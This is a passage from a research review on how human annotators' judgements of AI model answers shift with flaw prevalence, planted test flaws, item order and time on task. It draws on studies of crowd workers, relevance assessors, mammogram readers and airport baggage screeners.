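The reversal is less common in practical tasks. When people looked for road hazards, cancerous blood cells or matching fingerprints without feedback, the strict bias went away, but a lenient bias did not reliably replace it. Feedback also made a difference in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, where the shift towards strictness was nearly one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every display than in studies that gave none. Feedback at the end of each block made no reliable difference,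 but all six estimates of its effect came from one publication.

Annotators rarely learn whether a label was right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback probably exaggerate how reluctant annotators become to flag problems. Without feedback, an annotator may keep a steady criterion, or may start to flag trivial problems because serious ones have become scarce. In the second case, flags would hold steady while the model improved, which would look like drift. Lyu's explanation also suggests that scoring annotators may lower the hit rate it was supposed to protect, because they may learn how rare flaws are if nearly all of the feedback confirms that sound answers are sound.

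The experiments described here used dots, shapes, letters, X-ray images and cells, and none varied how often an AI system was wrong. A direct test would give annotators the same kind of model answers with errors in 2%, 10% or 30%, with and without feedback, and record both hits and false alarms. If annotators behave like the searchers in these experiments, their hit rate should fall as the model makes fewer errors, mostly because their criterion for reporting an error shifts.

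### Planting flaws to raise the apparent rate

If rarity makes people stricter about what they call a flaw, a project can plant more flaws. Wolfe and colleagues tried this in a baggage search task by inserting a short block in which half the displays contained a weapon and people received feedback on every response. People then detected more of the rare weapons in the rest of the task, even though the planted guns and knives were different images.

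Becker and colleagues tested whether scattered planted targets would work as well. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Some students had an added block like Wolfe's, and others had 50 planted targets spread through the task. After the student responded to a planted target, a red circle showed where it had been. Both methods raised the hit rate on the real displays by a similar amount over the same students' performance without planting. In every condition, students gave false alarms on fewer than 2.2% of displays without a target.

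The other three experiments had two targets, a T and an O, each in 10% of the real displays. Becker and colleagues varied how many of the 50 planted displays contained each letter. The more often they planted a letter, the more its detection improved, and detection of a letter they never planted did not improve. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, the overall hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, and the share of targets that students never looked at directly fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. The students looked first at objects that resembled the letter planted most often, but they did not inspect more objects.

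Planted flaws may therefore direct attention to particular kinds of error. If a project plants mostly wrong dates, annotators may check dates first and be no better at noticing an unsupported claim. The rarity of each kind of flaw also matters. Becker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people searched for two targets, and detection depended on how common each target was, not on how common targets were overall. An annotator who finds a style problem in every third answer could still be unprepared for an invented citation that appears once in 500.

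The fourth experiment tested whether planted targets work because of the feedback or because they make targets seem more common. For half of the 81 students, planted displays gave no feedback and looked exactly like real ones. These students still got better at detecting the frequently planted letter, which suggests that the apparent rate is the main cause. Feedback seemed to help with the rarely planted letter, but the evidence is weak because the two groups' gains did not differ significantly. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback because, without it, students learn nothing about the rate from planted targets they miss. Giving feedback only on planted flaws also avoids the problem with constant feedback, since every correction reminds the annotator that flaws exist.

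Airports have for years used threat image projection, in which software plants a fictitious gun or explosive in the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take extra training. According to Becker and colleagues, detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how much it helps with real threats. In breast screening, where a second reader often checks every image, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

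The letter searches understate how much planting would raise false alarms in annotation, because people seldom mistake an L for a T. False alarms were too rare for Becker and colleagues to calculate d′ or c, and their suggestion that planting improves discrimination still has to be confirmed on a harder task. In Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment, where the signals were subtle, more frequent signals raised both hits and false reports. In a study by Schwark and colleagues, false feedback that exaggerated how many targets people had missed also raised both. Lyu and colleagues note that misleading people like this raises ethical problems and would probably stop working once people realised the information was unreliable.

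The error-minimising reviewer with a d′ of 2 gives an idea of the cost. Suppose 20 of 1,000 real answers contain a flaw, and the reviewer sets the criterion by the apparent prevalence, counting planted and real flaws alike:

| Planted answers per 1,000 real ones | Apparent prevalence | Real flaws caught, out of 20 | Sound answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3 | 2 |
| 32 | 5% | 6 | 7 |
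| 89 | 10% | 9 | 18 |
| 225 | 20% | 12 | 44 |

With the first 32 planted answers, annotators catch three more real flaws and raise five more false alarms. Going from 89 to 225 planted answers, they catch another three but raise 26 or 27 more false alarms and have 136 more answers to read. Becker and colleagues planted many displays, one in six in the first experiment and one in four in the others, so their results do not show whether planting a few per cent would help. A project that only wants a more lenient criterion could instead tell annotators how serious a miss is, which adds no reading.

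Planting should also lose much of its effect if annotators recognise the planted items, which could easily happen if the project reuses them or writes errors that no model would make. Becker and colleagues did not test recognition, because their planted displays looked like the others until the student had responded. But if detection depends on how common flaws seem, an annotator who can spot the planted answers will leave them out of that judgement. In the example, the reviewer would go back to catching 3 of the 20 real flaws while scoring nearly 100% on the planted ones. Flaws taken from earlier model answers, including some that previous annotators missed, would be harder to recognise as planted and closer to the errors that the project wants people to find.

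## How the preceding items change the next judgement

How strict annotators are depends on the order of the items as well as the mix of flawed and sound ones. Carry-over effects take three main forms. In a contrast effect, a label moves away from the one before it, so an answer looks better after a poor one and worse after a good one. In assimilation, a label moves towards the one before it, so an answer is rated lower after a poor one. Annotators may also avoid repeating a label because a long run of identical labels seems unlikely to them. This is a form of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after several heads. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found signs of it in the decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

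Suppose five model answers, A to E, deserve 6, 6, 4, 2 and 2 on a seven-point scale. One annotator reads them from A to E and another from E to A. In the table, contrast and assimilation each move a score by one point whenever the preceding answer was better or worse. An annotator who avoids repeats moves the second of two equal scores one point towards the middle.

| Answer | Deserved score | Contrast, A to E | Contrast, E to A | Assimilation, A to E | Assimilation, E to A | No repeats, A to E | No repeats, E to A |
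|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If the project keeps only answers that score at least 4, contrast causes C to be rejected in one order and accepted in the other. Averaging the scores from the two orders brings C back to 4. But if both annotators had read from A to E, they would have agreed on a score of 3.

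### Sequence effects in crowdsourced labels

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for carry-over in four existing datasets and found clear evidence of it in three. Crowd workers had labelled all four in batches, and everyone who worked on a batch normally saw its items in the same order. Mathur and colleagues tested whether each label depended on the one before it, a relationship called autocorrelation, with the equation

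Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₂G + η

Here Yₜ is the worker's label for the current item, Yₜ₋₁ is the same worker's previous label, G is an expert reference label, and η is random error. If workers judge each item only on its merits, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ indicates assimilation, and a negative one indicates either contrast or avoidance of repeats.

| Task | Labels | β₁ for good workers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one text follows from another | Yes or no | −0.169 |
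| Decide which of two events came first | Two options | −0.567 |
| Rate the emotion in news headlines | Mostly 0 to 100 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Rate how well a translation keeps the meaning | 0 to 100 | +0.030 |

The coefficients for the two-option tasks come from logistic regression, so they describe odds and are not comparable with the others. The event-order coefficient of −0.567 multiplies the odds of a "true" label by about 0.57 if the previous label was also "true". A worker who would say "true" half the time after a "false" would say it only 36% of the time after a "true". For textual entailment, the drop would be from 50% to 46%. Workers needed only 60% agreement with the experts to count as "good". Among all workers, the event-order coefficient was positive but not significant. Workers who gave a whole batch the same label may have hidden the effect, because excluding them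 made the coefficient strongly negative.

The headline ratings may show no effect because workers rated six other qualities between one rating of anger, for example, and the next. The dataset was also small.

In the translation task, at least 15 workers scored each batch of 100 sentences. Good workers assimilated only slightly, with a coefficient of 0.030, compared with 0.192 for workers whose scores had failed quality control. Mathur and colleagues suspect that the workers who failed made too little effort. Among good workers, the effect also weakened during the batch, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. If fatigue made people copy their last score, one would expect the effect to strengthen. Mathur and colleagues attribute the weakening to workers learning to use the scale.

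In a worst-case comparison, the scores of sentences that followed a low-scoring sentence differed from those of sentences that followed a high-scoring one by 0.18 standard deviations when one worker scored each sentence. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the sentences in the same order. Such a gap could change the ranking of translation systems if one system's output always came after bad translations. Random ordering prevents that on average, but the scores of individual sentences remain biased, which is a problem for developers who train automatic metrics on them. The recommended remedy is to give every worker a separate random order, so that their errors are independent and tend to cancel out.

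### Early items and later standards

A run of earlier items can also shift an annotator's standard. Much of the evidence comes from relevance judgements, in which people rate how well a document answers a search query. Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, used three topics from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. According to Sakai, Tao and colleagues, in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, participants rated 48 documents per topic on a four-point scale, and the experimenters controlled how relevant the first 20 were. People who began with poor documents rated the later ones more highly than people who began with better ones. This is a contrast effect, but an equation that includes only the previous label might miss it, because the standard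 came from all 20 documents.

Older experiments found that people avoided very high or low scores early on, perhaps to save them for later documents. Sakai and colleagues think the seven-point scale may have been largely responsible, and note that the experiments used only one topic.

Some evidence points to assimilation instead. In *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels* (Shen, Lapedriza and Picard, 2019), crowd workers rated computer-generated faces from extremely negative to extremely positive. In the key experiment, the same neutral face appeared after two to four happy faces or after two to four sad or angry ones. Between 50% and 58% of the neutral faces got a higher average rating after happy faces, and 31% to 43% got a lower one. With only about ten ratings per condition, no single face showed a statistically significant difference. Some faces consistently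 showed the contrast pattern, so the direction of the effect may depend on the item as well as the task.

Annotators sometimes notice the effect themselves. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three annotators score 1,000 texts in random order from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rescored 250 of the texts, mostly ones on which the annotators had originally disagreed. In an interview afterwards, one said that several subjective texts in a row might have led them to look for signs of objectivity and rate the next texts as more objective. This is a contrast effect, though Gailit and colleagues did not check the remark against the scores.

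The scores are compatible with an effect of the preceding texts. On the second pass, the two annotators' scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. The change in neighbouring texts could explain part of this. Selection is another explanation, because texts chosen for large disagreements include many with unusual first scores, and their second scores would tend to be closer to the middle anyway.

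Contrast effects don't require tiredness or boredom, since language models can show them too. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave older language models batches of passages to rate for relevance. Each batch ended with the same moderately relevant passages but began with either irrelevant or highly relevant ones. The two GPT models and the smaller Llama 2 model tended to rate the final passages lower after highly relevant ones. The larger Llama 2 model did the same in short batches but showed the opposite pattern when eight passages preceded the final eight. A project that replaces some annotators with a model should also vary the order of items within the model's batches.

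### Separating carry-over from position

If labels become harsher late in a session, the annotator may be changing with time on task, or may simply be reacting to a run of good answers. A regression can separate these explanations if different annotators see the items in different orders:

label = item + annotator + β × position + γ × previous label + error

The item term is a constant for each item that captures its quality, and the annotator term captures each person's leniency. β is the average change in the label with each additional position in the session. γ is the carry-over effect, with the same signs as β₁ above.

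Without the annotator and position terms in the equation, other patterns could look like assimilation. A lenient annotator gives many high labels, so high labels follow high labels even without carry-over. If everyone becomes harsher during the session, early labels are higher than late ones, so neighbouring labels again resemble each other. This kind of decline occurs in surveys. Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho (2024), in *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, randomised the order of blocks in a survey about job tasks and found that respondents gave lower average ratings to tasks that came later.

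The annotator term also biases the estimate of γ. In a short batch, one high label noticeably raises the annotator's average, which makes the other labels look low. With no real carry-over, the estimate will be about −1/n, where n is the number of neighbouring pairs in the batch. For ten items, that is −0.11, enough to look like contrast. For 100 items it is only −0.01, though that is still a third of the effect that Mathur and colleagues found for good workers on translations. In the two-option tasks, they avoided this problem by leaving out the current label when they calculated how often each worker said "true".

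The previous label may also share a cause with the current one. An annotator in a generous mood for ten minutes will give consecutive high labels although neither influenced the other. Replacing the previous label with the previous item's quality, estimated from other annotators who saw it in other orders, helps with this. When the order is random, an annotator's mood cannot affect this measure. Including both the previous label and the previous item's quality can also help distinguish contrast, which depends on how good the last item was, from avoidance of repeats, which depends on the label the annotator gave it.

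All this fails if every annotator sees the same order. In the example of the five answers, C would always come third, right after B. If its average score is 3, C may deserve a 3, or it may deserve a 4 and have lost a point, either through contrast with B or because scores fall by half a point with each place in the queue. The data would look the same in all three cases. In the equation, each item's position never varies, so any value of β fits equally well once the item constants are adjusted to compensate. More annotators would make the average more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

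Statistical software will still report a value for γ, because annotators disagree about B and so have different previous labels when they judge C. But this value reflects only those differences, so any effect B has on everyone's judgement of C becomes part of C's apparent quality.

The translation study's reference score was the average of workers who had all seen the same order, so it contained part of the carry-over it was supposed to control for. The averages of the top and bottom thirds of a bell-shaped distribution are about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a coefficient of 0.030 predicts a gap of about 0.07 between sentences that follow good and bad ones. The measured gaps were 0.18 and 0.12. These may be too high, because the comparison did not adjust for the quality of the sentences being scored, and in a single fixed order some better sentences will follow good ones by chance. The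 actual effect is probably between the predicted and measured gaps.

Researchers can solve the problem by using reference labels from experts who saw the items in another order, or by having a second group of annotators label the items in a different order. The simplest way to do the latter is to give the second group the same batch in reverse, as some breast-screening researchers have done with mammograms.

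### Choosing an order

Showing each annotator the items in a separate random order keeps them from all making the same error on the same item, though it does not remove carry-over. The benefit comes from averaging several people's labels, so a single label is no more accurate than before. Randomisation also lets the project measure carry-over and position effects later, if it stores the order in which each person saw the items.

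Random order appears to slow annotators only slightly. Sakai and colleagues judged documents for search topics they had written themselves, with 25 topics in random order and 25 with the likely relevant documents first. They took 27.4 seconds per document in random order and 25.7 seconds in the sorted order, a difference that could easily be chance. Finding the first relevant document took about 121 seconds in random order and 80 in the sorted order. That delay could matter for new annotators who learn the task from good examples, but showing them a few examples before the session would solve this.

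Measured agreement may also fall when annotators see items in different orders. Shen and colleagues found a kappa of 0.250 when annotators saw faces in the same order and 0.219 when the order varied. A second measure of disagreement did not differ significantly, so the evidence is weak. But the direction makes sense, because annotators who share an order also share its carry-over effects, which can raise their agreement. A manager who chose the order with the highest kappa might therefore choose the worse design.

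Search evaluations often sort documents so that those ranked highly by many systems, which are likely to be relevant, come first. *The Effect of Document Order and Topic Difficulty on Assessor Agreement* (2016), a pilot study, found higher agreement when documents were ordered by identification number than when they went from most to least relevant. *Presentation Ordering Effects On Assessor Agreement* (Damessie, Culpepper and colleagues, 2018) seemed to find the reverse, with higher agreement in the sorted order than in a random one, but it used only 240 topic-document pairs. A study by Sakai and colleagues, with over 32,000 pairs, found a difference too small to matter in practice.

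That larger study did find that sorting made annotators favour documents popular with many search engines, and comparisons of search engines changed somewhat with the ordering method. Test collections built this way were also slightly more robust when new search engines came along. For flaw detection, the equivalent would be to start with the answers that a model suspects are wrong. Annotators might then rely on the sorting, expecting flaws at the top and few further down.

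Grouping tasks into blocks by topic lets an annotator keep one subject and one part of the guidelines in mind, which should make successive tasks easier. Whether this makes annotators faster or more accurate remains untested here. The relevance studies grouped documents by topic and still found carry-over, so blocks do not prevent it.

The closest experiment, *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), grouped tweets by question instead. It randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task in which each judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language.

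| Arrangement of the questions | Tweets called hate speech | Tweets called offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

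When the questions came in blocks, annotators flagged more tweets for whichever question came first. The difference was 4.6 percentage points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second block. Contrast is another possible explanation, because rude tweets may seem mild to an annotator who has just checked 50 tweets for hate speech. The study design cannot separate these two explanations. Models trained on hate speech labels collected when that question came second also needed more training data to perform acceptably, although this result comes from a single training run at each data size.

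A project that groups items into blocks by topic should at least randomise the order of the blocks, and of the items within them, for each annotator. Otherwise annotators always label the last topic when they are most tired, and the effects of fatigue on its labels will look like properties of the topic.

Annotators need time to calibrate, which is a reason to start with easy items. In support of this, assimilation weakened within the translation batches, and Scholer and colleagues suggest that people adjust their standards as they see more varied documents. Neither finding implies that the whole queue should run from easy to hard, and neither study tested that order.

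Sorting items from easy to hard makes a vigilance decrement difficult to measure, because errors will rise towards the end of the session even if the annotator stays fully alert. Somebody also has to rate the difficulty in advance, which requires extra labels or a model. A short warm-up avoids most of these problems. The project could start each session with a few poor, average and excellent items, discard those labels, and present the remaining items in random order. A warm-up of uniformly good items would set a high standard for everything that follows.

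In active learning, a model trains on the labels collected so far and then selects the items people label next. Uncertainty sampling selects the items whose predicted labels are least certain, while relevance sampling selects those most likely to be relevant according to the model. The aim is to train a good model with fewer labels, so giving up active learning could add far more annotation time than shuffling items within a batch would.

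The way documents are selected for review changes the annotators' standard. *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (Roegiest and Cormack, 2016) reports a laboratory study in which people judged the same documents relevant 54% of the time among randomly chosen or uncertain documents, but only 42% of the time among those chosen by relevance sampling. This fits a contrast effect, in which an ordinary document looks less relevant in a set full of good matches. It also agrees with a 2010 experiment by Smucker and Jethani, in which people were more likely to call documents relevant in lists with few relevant ones. Both results run opposite to the usual low-prevalence effect in visual search, but they match the experiments in which people without feedback widened a category as examples became rare.

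A shift of 12 percentage points could mislead a project in two ways. If annotators label the training data during relevance sampling and the test data in random order, the classifier learns a stricter standard than the one used to label the test data, so it will look worse than it is. The shift can also develop during the campaign. As the model improves and finds more relevant documents, annotators may become stricter without any change in the guidelines, which would look like drift.

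When an algorithm chooses each batch, the project can randomise the order for each annotator only within that batch. Larger batches leave more room for shuffling, but the model then updates less often and may need more labels to reach the same performance. Adding random items to every batch would give annotators a steadier basis for comparison, but the algorithm would choose a smaller share of the items. To measure the remaining shift in judgement, the project can mix items labelled early in the campaign, unmarked, into later batches. If the same annotators now call fewer of them relevant, their standard has shifted, but a regression would still be needed to tell whether the surrounding items or the passage of time caused the change.

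## Time on task among radiologists, baggage screeners and examiners

Researchers gave mammograms to a second reader in reverse order to look for a vigilance decrement among people doing their real job. In 2024 Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 publications on the decrement in the medical research database Medline, but only four earlier studies of it in real work. Two of these were about radar operators. A brief 1944 report, which did not give the number of operators, described more misses after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. A later study of 16 operators, with simulated data mixed into live air traffic, found no decline. The other two studies covered airport baggage screening and breast screening in Norway.

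Rules on working time predate this evidence. British guidance for cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European law requires airport screeners to stop inspecting X-ray images after 20 minutes.

### Reversing one reader's order

In England two readers independently examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describe readers working through batches of 30 to 50 women at about two women a minute. Both readers normally followed the same order, so if each became less vigilant towards the end, both would be least vigilant for the same women.

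Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, examined four years of records from one centre, covering seven readers and over 170,000 cases. The recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break of more than an hour than in the next ten. The sample was too small to show whether cancer detection also changed.

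Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reported the randomised trial that followed. In 46 centres, software randomly assigned each batch to be read forwards by both readers, backwards by both, or in opposite directions, with either the first or the second reader going backwards. Reading in opposite directions should have made the two readers' best periods fall on different women, so that one would catch what the other missed. Because the same-order and opposite-order groups both included reversed batches, readers could not tell which group a batch belonged to.

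Reversing the order made no difference. Among 1,194,147 women, readers found cancer in 0.88% when they used opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes the one extra cancer per 2,000 women that the trial was designed to detect. Rates of recall and of disagreement between readers did not change either. In most centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that hid it. Readers departed from the assigned order for 13% of women in the reversed group, which may have slightly diluted any effect.

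The typical batch covered only 35 women and took less than half an hour, so the trial gives good evidence against a large decline in short sessions but little evidence about longer ones.

### Two hundred mammograms without a break

Many readers went through several batches in a row. The trial software had recorded the time of every decision, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) could join consecutive batches into sessions of up to 200 women. They counted 20 minutes without a decision as a break. The data covered 360 readers and 1,069,566 women. The analysis used only the first reader's decisions, which no one else's opinion could have influenced. Screening had found cancer in 8,761 women, and over three years of follow-up the researchers identified another 2,046 who developed symptoms later, so they could estimate how many cancers the readers had missed.

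Readers recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session, 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last rates is 28,400 recalls. The mean reading time per woman also fell, from 73.7 seconds to 55.1, with half of the drop in the first 20 cases.

Neither cancer detection nor the hit rate changed significantly with position in the session. Because cancers are rare, the detection estimate is less precise than the size of the study suggests. For every five additional women, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise, so the data are consistent with either no change or a modest decline.

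Even without an effect of time on task, recalls would fall during a session if more of the women attending for the first time came early, because readers recall about 8% of them and only about 3% of the others. In the trial's analysis, adjusting for age and previous attendance reduced the fall in the odds of recall over the first 40 cases from 17% to 11%. The reversed batches gave a stronger check because the two readers read the same cases in opposite orders, and recalls fell and reading sped up in both. Reversing the order did not help to find more cancers, but it ruled out the order of appointments as the explanation for the fall in recalls.

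Readers also chose how long to work. If fast readers with low recall rates worked the longest sessions, only their decisions would appear at the late positions, and average recall rates and reading times would fall even if no individual reader changed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only sessions above a minimum length, so that the same sessions supplied both the early and the late cases. Recall rates and reading times still fell over the session at every minimum length they used.

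This removes differences between readers, but each reader still chooses when to stop. Someone who feels tired can stop after 60 cases, so readers reach a 150th case only on days when they feel able to go on. The results therefore cannot be used to predict the performance of someone who has to continue.

### Stricter readers

The researchers compared cases 2 to 30, 31 to 60, 61 to 90 and 91 to 200 to separate discrimination (d′) from the criterion. The criterion became stricter, with no corresponding change in d′. Readers also spent less time on each case. The researchers interpret both changes using the multiple-decision model, in which searchers demand more evidence and give up sooner.

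A stricter criterion normally lowers the hit rate. Readers wrongly recalled 4.7% of healthy women in the first 30 cases of a working day and 3.5% in cases 91 to 200. If a reader caught 75% of cancers at the start and d′ stayed at 2.35, this change in criterion would lower the hit rate to about 70%. That loss, one in 16 of the cancers the reader would otherwise catch, is small enough to have gone undetected in the study.

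Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer two reasons why the real loss may be smaller. First, readers in England recall women so readily that stricter judgement may mainly exclude those with the faintest signs, few of whom have cancer. Second, experts form an overall impression of a mammogram quickly, sometimes within a quarter of a second, and this guides them to the areas that matter. A shorter search would therefore reduce their accuracy less than a novice's.

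Breaks partly reversed the fall in recall rate. After at least eight hours away from reading, the rate began at about 5% and fell to 3.5% by the 200th case. When every break of 20 minutes or more was counted as a new start, it began at 4.7% and fell to 3.2%. Rest restored lost detections in Mackworth's experiments, but here it brought more false alarms and no measurable gain in cancers found. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting readers work through up to 200 cases if they wish, with few interruptions and breaks of their own choosing. This advice is sound if detection stays constant over the session. If detection falls by 8%, the value of the longer session depends on how many avoided unnecessary recalls would justify one missed cancer.

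### A small loss in Norway

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, did find a loss. They used 2.9 million readings in which 148 radiologists assessed mammograms from 610,104 women, and they treated a 15-minute pause as the end of a session. The table gives their adjusted estimates and the d′ and c calculated from them.

| Position in session | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
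|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60th | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Between the 10th and the 200th case, the Norwegian radiologists' detections fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 women, or by about 10%. Discrimination hardly changed while the criterion more than doubled, so stricter judgement can explain almost all of the lost detections. The English estimate of the decline was similar, at 8%, so the two studies' data differ less than their conclusions. The decline was statistically significant in Norway but not in England.

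False alarms also have different consequences in Norway, where a suspicious score from either radiologist leads to a discussion in which colleagues decide whether to recall the woman. Most false alarms therefore take up a few minutes of staff time, and avoiding one does less to offset a missed cancer than avoiding a recall does in England.

The exact size of the Norwegian loss is uncertain. Cancers clustered at the start of sessions, probably because radiographers or the first reader had flagged suspicious cases. When a radiologist read a single case between two breaks, the detection rate was 47.7 per 1,000, more than ten times the average. Backmann and colleagues left the first three positions out of their models, but if some flagged cases came later than that, the early hit rates are too high and the decline looks steeper than it was. All the hit rates are also too high, because the study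 had no data on cancers that both radiologists missed.

Radiologists in Norway also sped up, from a median of 35 seconds on the 10th case to 23 on the 150th. Backmann and colleagues attribute only 17% of the fall in detections to this faster reading. They suggest sessions of about 60 to 70 cases, far fewer than the English researchers would allow.

### Radiologists in test conditions

Radiologists who take part in experiments show larger and less consistent changes. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six studies, combining two similar ones to give five sets of data. In each study, 8 to 22 readers worked through prepared sets of images. Between 41% and 76% of the images were abnormal, compared with about 1% in real breast screening.

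| Images read in one session | Change in hit rate (percentage points) | Change in false alarm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 | −3 (not significant) |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 | −5 (not significant) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 (not significant) | −27 |
| 50 mammograms | −7 (not significant) | −7 (not significant) |
| 27 mammograms | +15 | −8 |

The false alarm rate fell in every set, as it did in real screening. The hit rate dropped most for the CT scans, each of which had 20 sections that scrolled past at a fixed speed. This was the only set in which readers could not control how long they looked, but it also had the most images per case. In the shortest set, readers caught more cancers as they went on, possibly because they were warming up.

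None of the six studies was designed to measure time on task. Most used only a few case orders, so harder images may have come late by chance, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. A fall of 41 points is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the participants knew that no patient depended on them.

### Baggage screeners

Airport screeners looking for weapons work under more time pressure than mammogram readers. Airports can measure screeners' hit rates during ordinary work by planting fictitious threats in the X-ray images.

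Time on task seems to affect baggage screeners more when they work at a faster pace. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meuter and Lacherez (2016) found a stable hit rate, the share of threats detected, during sessions of up to 30 minutes when screeners had few images to inspect. When they had more than 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

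In a four-month study at an international airport, Buser and colleagues randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or the usual 20. They analysed 436,512 images from the 41 screeners who completed at least eight sessions. All worked in a quiet room away from the passengers and had at most 20 seconds per bag. Among screeners in the 60-minute group, the hit rate stayed stable at low and average loads and fell only when the load was high. As a session went on, they also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search.

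The evidence for the effect of load is weaker than this suggests. Buser and colleagues report a positive coefficient for the interaction between time and load, which would mean that detection declined less under high load, but their text describes the opposite. The group allowed an hour could also stop when tired and stopped after 35 minutes on average, so the later data again come from people who felt able to continue. Buser and colleagues recommend considering sessions of 30 or 40 minutes rather than an hour.

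Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 planted threats shown to 1,482 screeners over two years, in sessions of 5 to 25 minutes. The hit rate fell with time on task, and it fell faster under high load, but both effects were small. One standard deviation more time on task lowered the odds of a hit by 2.5%, which would reduce a 90% hit rate to about 89.8%. Working in a quiet remote room instead of beside the passengers raised the odds by 11%, and differences between individual screeners were larger than any of these effects.

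Neither airport recorded false alarms on harmless bags, so the field data cannot show whether screeners became stricter, needing more evidence before flagging a bag, or worse at telling threats from harmless items. Simulations with professional screeners suggest they became stricter. In a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, hits, false alarms and reaction times were all lower in later hours than in the first. Buser and colleagues cite Rubinstein's explanation that screeners conserve effort by speeding up and changing how readily they respond, before their capacity runs out. In another simulation, which lasted one hour, screeners became stricter after the first 20 minutes, and those who worked without breaks reported more distress than those who took them. A stable hit rate therefore doesn't prove that a long session is harmless to the person.

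### Examiners

Examiners who score essays or spoken answers do work more like rating chatbot answers than radiologists or baggage screeners do, because they grade every item instead of searching for a rare target. In *A Study on the Impact of Fatigue on Human Raters When Scoring Speaking Responses*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) had 72 raters score recorded answers from an English test on four schedules, with different lengths of working day and unbroken session. Scoring was generally better on schedules with shorter days and sessions.

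The study compares schedules that span hours, so it is more relevant to fatigue over a shift than to the early drop Mackworth found. Scores on a scale, like preference labels, do not show whether a rater missed a mistake or judged it less harshly.

### Which differences apply to annotators

Control over pace is the best-supported explanation for why professionals' performance declines less than that of laboratory observers. Mammogram readers, who could look as long as they liked and stop when they liked, lost few or no detections. Baggage screeners lost more when the images came fast, and radiologists who saw CT scans at a fixed speed lost the most. Annotators usually have the same control as the mammogram readers, especially if they are paid by the hour with no target, but a time limit or per-item pay brings their conditions closer to those of a busy security lane.

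Few annotators have a radiologist's expertise. Mammogram readers in England must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and much of their speed depends on recognising the look of an abnormal image. Annotators who have sorted thousands of similar pictures may develop a comparable skill. A first glance probably cannot reveal a wrong date in a paragraph, even to a doctor or lawyer who knows the subject, so faster reading would probably reduce text annotators' accuracy more than radiologists'.

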